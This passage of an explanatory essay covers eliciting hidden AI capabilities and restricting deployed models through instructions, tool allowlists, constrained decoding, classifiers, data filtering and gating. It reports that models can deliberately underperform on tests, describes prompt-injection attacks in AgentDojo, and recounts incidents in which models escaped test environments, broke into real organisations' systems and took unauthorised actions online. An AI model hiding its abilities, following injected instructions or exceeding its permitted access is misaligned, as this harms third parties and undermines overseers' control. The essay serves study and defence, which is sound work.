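In one small model, the position was −28 when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached about +31, then rose steeply. Moving the position to 0 recovered only about a quarter of the lost performance. The earlier attempts may have failed because a shift that stops short of the threshold has almost no effect.

On multiple-choice questions, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. On three models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on models protected by circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts the model's internal activity each time it processes text.

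These numbers overstate how useful the method is for finding an unknown ability, because it needs a few examples of the model answering well. In the main experiments, these came from using the password, and a tester who has the password can unlock the ability without the method. The directions also differed between kinds of lock, so one that opened a password lock did not help when a prompt had told the model to answer wrongly. But a direction found with school science questions brought out hazardous knowledge in the same model, which is consistent with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that unlocking spreads across subjects.

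A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability if the model might have reason to hide what it can do.

### Searching for abilities that nobody listed

All these methods start with a task that a person chose. In 2025, Lu, Hu and Clune proposed Automated Capability Discovery, in which a model chooses the tasks. One model, the "scientist", generates a task and a way to score it, and another, the "subject", attempts it. The scientist uses the results of earlier tasks to generate new ones that are meant to be interestingly different. Software then sorts the results into groups. The same model can fill both roles and so explore its own capabilities.

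This method produced thousands of tasks in dozens of broad areas when applied to models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The results included surprising failures as well as successes. People who judged the answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

A search like this can suggest where to look, and it costs much less than a team of experts. But the scientist can propose only tasks it can describe, and the results are only as good as its scoring. The scientist might well have suggested old ciphers before anyone gave Tomokiyo's list to a chatbot, but it would have had more trouble with a task whose answer neither it nor anyone else could check.

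Models are also still unreliable at designing tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. METR rates the work of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, on such tasks as borderline acceptable, compared with clearly unacceptable a year earlier.

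How would a tester know when to stop searching? A rule from the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough answer. If tasks come at random from some source, the chance that the next one belongs to a new group is about

(number of groups seen exactly once) / (number of tasks so far).

If 40 groups had appeared only once after 1,000 tasks, the rule would estimate that about 4% of further tasks would fall into new groups. This estimate applies only to tasks from the same source. If a scientist model never generated tasks about photographs, the estimate could reach 0% without any test of whether the subject model can tell where a photograph was taken. The rule also assumes that tasks are drawn at random, which isn't true when the scientist model deliberately looks for new ones.

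### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

Companies use test results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for some use. An inability argument is the simplest kind. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, for example, it doesn't matter much whether users get around its safeguards. Someone making this argument needs to establish several things:

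- The tests must cover what the harm requires. A model that fails one test of laboratory knowledge may still be able to help by another route.
- The testers must have tried at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model, with similar tools and budgets.
- There must be a margin for later improvement, since a better prompt or new scaffolding can do as much for a model as several times the training.

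The middle requirement is the hardest to check. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers ordinary ways fine-tuning could fall short. A model might perform best with a strategy unlike anything a person would do, so training it to imitate people would hold it back. It might also need more examples than the testers have, or pick up abilities from its context that fine-tuning can't teach. The post calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

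In its *Pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 was not capable enough to carry out complex sabotage reliably without anyone noticing. But it said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities. It found the general argument reassuring but not sufficient, and added a separate analysis of the main ways sabotage could happen.

### When models pass the tests

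An inability argument also needs tests that the model fails, and these are running out. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. In a simple form,

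P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and a is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the probability is one half. To find h accurately, METR needs plenty of tasks around that length, including some that the model fails.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reported that the latest models could do most of its tasks. Soon afterwards, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and adds that METR had often estimated how long these would take people instead of measuring it. For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes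 that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

A test of five tasks can't establish much about how often a model succeeds. If a model passes all five and we treat them as independent trials, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. A model that succeeds on just over half of such tasks could therefore get the same result as one that never fails.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers, and so could not automate research in a dangerous way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. In another version of the review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone.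 It agreed because its own later tests suggested that the model could not automate research in this way, and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field.

That last reason relies on use as a kind of test. Thousands of people who wanted to succeed had tried the model for months with their own tools. They failed under a much wider range of conditions than a company could arrange before release, but this evidence comes too late to help decide whether to release the model.

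Benzinga (2026) reports that, in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its internal research, but was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. In November, according to Newsroom America, a METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. If so, either the company was wrong in August or its models reached that threshold within about three months.

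METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but also getting harder to measure.

Work that nobody can score automatically, such as choosing a research direction, remains difficult to test. In METR's new tests, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, and OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks. These failures could support an inability argument, but the tests had few tasks and debatable scores. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

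## Can a deployer hold a general model to one task?

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. Chris White, a software engineer who was looking at cars there, noticed that the chat window was labeled "powered by ChatGPT". He tested how general it was by asking for a Python program, and the chatbot wrote one, according to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*. The Autopian describes screenshots in which it helped with code for the Navier-Stokes equations, which model how fluids flow. Another visitor, Chris Bakke, got it to offer a $58,195 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT error offers customer a Chevy for $1* (2023). The dealership took the chatbot down.

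A month later, the musician Ashley Beauchamp complained that the parcel company DPD's chatbot was useless at answering queries but had written a poem about how terrible DPD was. The chatbot also swore and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of its chat, according to Fox Business' *DPD AI error causes chatbot to swear*.

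Neither company had much reason to be surprised, since ChatGPT's ability to write programs and poems was already widely known. The damage was also small, since the dealership's chatbot could write that a car cost $1 but apparently had no way to sell one. The head of the firm that supplied the chatbot told Gizmodo that people had spent hours trying to make it misbehave, that many of these attempts had failed, and that it never disclosed confidential data.

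A deployer can hold a general model completely to one task if the service has only a few possible outputs. If the service writes free text, the deployer can strictly limit the model's actions but can keep its answers on topic only most of the time.

### Telling the model to stay on its task

The easiest way to restrict a general model to one task is to instruct it to stay on that task. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants with jobs such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments, and listed what each should and should not answer. They then asked each assistant questions about its job, plain factual questions on other subjects, and the same off-topic questions reworded to look relevant. The table gives results in English for some of the models.

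| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 8% | 78% |

The best models did well, but a deployer could not have assumed that every capable model would. Some models also refused less often after a single lapse. After Llama-3.3, acting as a personnel assistant, had answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53%.

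Stricter instructions can make a service worse at its job. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the instructions after every question, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of the disguised questions and still answered 98% of the on-topic ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of the disguised questions, but the share of on-topic questions it answered fell from 97% to 57%. Customers of a parcel service would probably rather it sometimes answered off-topic questions than left four in ten questions about parcels unanswered.

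These are 2025 models, and newer ones may follow instructions better. An instruction still leaves all of a model's abilities in place, and the deployer has to measure how often the model follows it. At GPT-5's rate for plain questions, a service that received 10,000 of them would answer about 160.

### Limiting what the service can do

A tool allowlist is a list of the only external actions a model may call. It applies the computer security principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975: a program should have only the permissions its job requires. If the dealership's chatbot can look up prices but has no tool for changing them, no conversation can change a price.

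Researchers mostly test allowlists against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent will read. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary jobs in a simulated office or bank, and some of the text it reads contains such instructions. AgentDojo measures how often the attack works and how often the agent finishes the user's job.

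*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against rules about the tool and the details of the call. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise 20 recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, and one email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The rules allow the agent to read 20 emails and to post to that one account. No rule allows it to send email, so the program blocks the call even if the model tries to follow the planted instruction.

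A language model writes these rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary logic software then checks whether a change would permit anything new. If it would, someone must approve it. Only 6% of changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers imitated a careless user by approving every change automatically. The agent finished about as many jobs as before. When a person reviewed the changes, no attacks succeeded.

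Even limiting an agent to a simple list of tools helps a lot. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates published AgentDojo results for a defence in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. With this defence, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent finished 69.7% of ordinary jobs, compared with 67.1% with no defence. Shi and colleagues found that the same method reduced the number of jobs completed in their tests, because it allows or removes a whole tool without considering how the agent will use it.

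An allowlist is only as strong as the software that enforces it. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, used seL4 to enforce one. seL4 is a very small operating-system kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that it enforces permissions. (Computer scientists also call these permissions "capabilities", but they are not abilities.) Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment, and the kernel blocks any call an agent lacks permission to make.

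Alhindi gave the agent only the functions that each AgentDojo job needed. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%, and the kernel blocked all 2,095 attempts to call other functions. When there was no attack, the agent finished 58% of jobs, down from 68%. This drop was not statistically significant, but with only 37 jobs, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The permissions were also a best case, because Alhindi took them from the benchmark's solution to each job. A deployer who has to choose permissions before knowing what users will ask would probably grant more.

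All the attacks that still succeeded used functions that the job required. About half used the payment function to pay the attacker, which was possible because permission to pay a bill does not specify who gets the money. A deployer can add a list of approved recipients, but the list can also block legitimate payments. In a small test described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), such a list reduced the share of ordinary jobs completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a first payment to someone new.

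Permissions that look safe separately can also be unsafe together. Alhindi built a team of agents to pay a company's suppliers. The agent that read email could not access the bank, but the agents could pass text to one another. In 23 of 40 runs, a note planted in an email reached the coordinating agent, and in 7 of those, that agent changed a supplier's bank details. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that contained no language model and passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, none of the note got through. This matches the advice in language-theoretic security that ordinary software should accept only the simplest input that will do the job.

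Tool allowlists do little to stop a chatbot like Watsonville's from writing Python for a customer, because writing text is not a tool call. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover attacks that only affect what an agent writes.

### Limiting what the service can write

Constrained decoding restricts the text itself. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program called a mask then sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1:

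new p(t) = p(t) / Z if token t is permitted, and 0 if it is not,

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens.

Suppose a parcel company uses a general model only to sort messages, and the model may return one of five labels, each a single token. The table shows made-up probabilities for two messages, one about a crushed parcel and one asking for a Python program.

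| Next token | Crushed parcel, before mask | Crushed parcel, after mask | Python request, before mask | Python request, after mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| damaged | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| late | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| lost | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| refund | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| other | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.80 |
| Any other token | 0.20 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

Without the mask, the model would almost certainly start to answer the request for a program. The mask prevents this, so the model most likely returns "other" instead. Because the mask doesn't change the weights, the model is still just as able to write Python.

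The amount of information in each reply also has a limit. A choice among five labels carries at most

log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

An unconstrained 500-token reply, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, can carry up to 500 × log₂ 100,000, or about 8,300 bits. Getting that much information from the sorting service would take about 3,600 calls. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure for longer outputs. They add up the logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step, so text that the format fixes completely adds nothing.

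However, the number of bits in a label doesn't measure its consequences. If the company's software automatically pays everyone whose message gets the label "refund", one wrong label costs money. A mask also can't identify which permitted label is correct.

Many companies use masks more loosely, to make a model's output follow a format such as JSON, which other programs can read. This does much less to hold a model to its task. If the format has a customer reply field that accepts any text, the model can fill it with a poem or a Python program and the output will still be valid JSON.

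Zhang and colleagues tighten formats by listing what may go in each place. In one set of 90 database queries, every query referred to a column that did not exist. Their program looks up the database's columns and permits only those names, so the model cannot make this mistake, though it can still pick the wrong column. The method slowed text generation by an average of 17.3%. Simpler masks take very little time to compute. *XGrammar* (2024), which describes a widely used program, reports that the program computes the mask for JSON in under 40 millionths of a second per token.

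### Do strict formats make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats could worsen models' performance on reasoning tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words, but could improve it on classification. Later researchers have disagreed about whether the mask causes the decline.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured separately how asking for a format in the prompt and forbidding some tokens with a mask affect accuracy on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. For six models with downloadable weights, the request reduced accuracy by an average of about 4 percentage points, and the mask reduced it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost almost nothing from the request, and some improved. One of these, GPT-5.4-nano, still did far worse when a mask enforced formats other than JSON, losing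 59 points on mathematics in one case. A deployer should therefore test the specific model and format it plans to use together.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking itself does no harm if the comparison is fair. Their proof starts with a model that has finished its reasoning and would give the right answer with probability p. If the mask permits that answer, the probability becomes p/Z, where Z is now the product of the permitted shares at each step. Since Z is at most 1, p/Z is at least p. In the crushed-parcel example, the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. In experiments on eleven models, masked models did at least as well as unmasked ones given the same prompt and format.

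The two results are compatible, because the proof assumes that the reasoning is already complete. Lee and colleagues' models often had to reason inside the format, where a mask can affect the reasoning. A format with no room for reasoning is worse. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports 51% accuracy when models only had to write valid JSON, but 10% when they had to reply with a function call, because in practice they skipped the reasoning. Letting models reason first and format the answer afterwards recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for one model and 87% for another.

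The parcel company can also let the model reason freely, apply the mask only to the label, and pass nothing else to the customer or to other software. The customer still gets at most 2.3 bits, and the label is more likely to be right, but the company pays for the extra tokens.

### Classifiers on the way in and out

A service that needs to produce free text can use a second model, a classifier, to check each request or answer and block those it classifies as unacceptable. Unlike a mask, a classifier can take into account the meaning of a whole reply. But it is also a trained model, so it blocks some acceptable text and lets some unacceptable text through.

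The best-known published figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mainly about dangerous weapons, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 test prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the service refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

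Harmful requests are rare, so even at a rate of 0.38%, most blocked requests could be harmless. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful and the classifiers catch 96 of them. They would also block about 3,800 harmless ones, so only about 2.5% of the blocked requests would be harmful. In 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computation. At that rate, it would block about 500 harmless requests in a million.

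These figures do not apply to a car dealership. Someone would have to decide whether a question about loan repayments or a rival's cars counts as off-topic, and then measure how well a classifier applies that decision to real customers. The dealership classifier's errors would probably matter less than Anthropic's, since a chatbot that occasionally writes a program would only embarrass the dealership, while even a few failures may be too many if the forbidden content is dangerous.

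### Leaving knowledge out of the model

Instructions, allowlists, masks and classifiers all leave the model's knowledge intact. A developer can instead exclude a subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

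The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, often needed only a single example to bring back an ability they had hidden by fine-tuning. The filtering result fits Drexler's argument that information missing from everything a system receives will be missing from its outputs.

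O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the context, for example through a search tool. So filtering protects much better when the deployer also controls which documents the service can read.

Filtering is of little use to most deployers because it has to happen before training. A dealership that rents access to a finished model can't do it. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can remove specialised text about dangerous viruses and keep most of biology, but the ability to attack software is so close to ordinary programming that removing it might well make the model worse at programming. The experiments also used fairly small models, and a much more capable model might work out more of the missing material from what remains.

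### One model with two sets of safeguards

Gating makes an ability available only to approved users or for approved requests. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small number of approved organisations, at first those defending important software, and Claude Fable 5, which went to everyone. According to Anthropic's system card, both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building frontier AI models.

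When one of these classifiers detects such a subject in Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release), and the app tells the user. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Anthropic used the same arrangement in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The same weights can have different exposed capabilities for different customers. A published score for Mythos 5 is a poor guide to what a member of the public can get from Fable 5, and a score for Fable 5 greatly understates what their shared weights can do. Anthropic considers it extremely difficult, though not impossible, to get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

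People who have legitimate work but no approval get the weaker model. Developers have responded by widening the approved group. In August 2026, Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its security product and announced plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI introduced a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 for users who verify their identity. Each expansion makes the ability more useful to defenders but also relies on the company to judge more people correctly.

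### A boundary that was not there

In several incidents in 2026, people were wrong about where a restriction applied. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Their only permitted route out was a program for fetching software packages, and Alhindi notes that they escaped through a flaw in that program.

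Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The test instructions had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

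Anthropic had switched off the classifiers it uses in released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. This left the network boundary as the main restriction on what the models could reach. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It still believed the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

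A boundary can also be in the wrong place because someone chose to put it there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Drexler hopes to control services through what they can access, but this depends on someone checking that access. Even the mathematical proofs about the seL4 kernel cover only certain versions and hardware, and Alhindi acknowledges that the prototype ran on a version the proofs do not cover. The program that connected the prototype's agents to the language model also ran outside the kernel's control.

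### Guarantees about the system and about the model

A mask or an allowlist can guarantee limits on a system, but not on the model inside it. A correctly working mask lets the sorting service return only its five labels, and a correctly working permission check prevents an agent from calling a tool it has no permission to use. Both limits hold regardless of which model is inside or how capable it is. Engineers can inspect the software and configuration that enforce them, and can sometimes prove that the software is correct. But the limits would not apply if someone copied the weights and ran them elsewhere.

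Filtering training data changes the model, so its effect is present in every copy of the weights. The evidence for it comes from experiments in which models failed to recover an ability after a certain amount of further training, and the result holds only while the context does not contain the missing information. Like other claims of inability, this one applies to a model only under stated conditions.

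Instructions and classifiers don't guarantee that a model stays on its task. How often an instruction works depends on the model's tendencies, and can change completely when the model is replaced. In Lei and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 8% of plain off-topic questions and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95%. How often a classifier works depends on the mix of requests and on the answers it judges, so a new model can change that too.

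The difference matters most when a supplier updates the model. DPD said its chatbot went wrong after a system update. A company that relies on an instruction needs to repeat its tests after every update, but may not hear about the update in time. The sorting service would still return one of five labels, although the company would have to check whether the labels were still correct.
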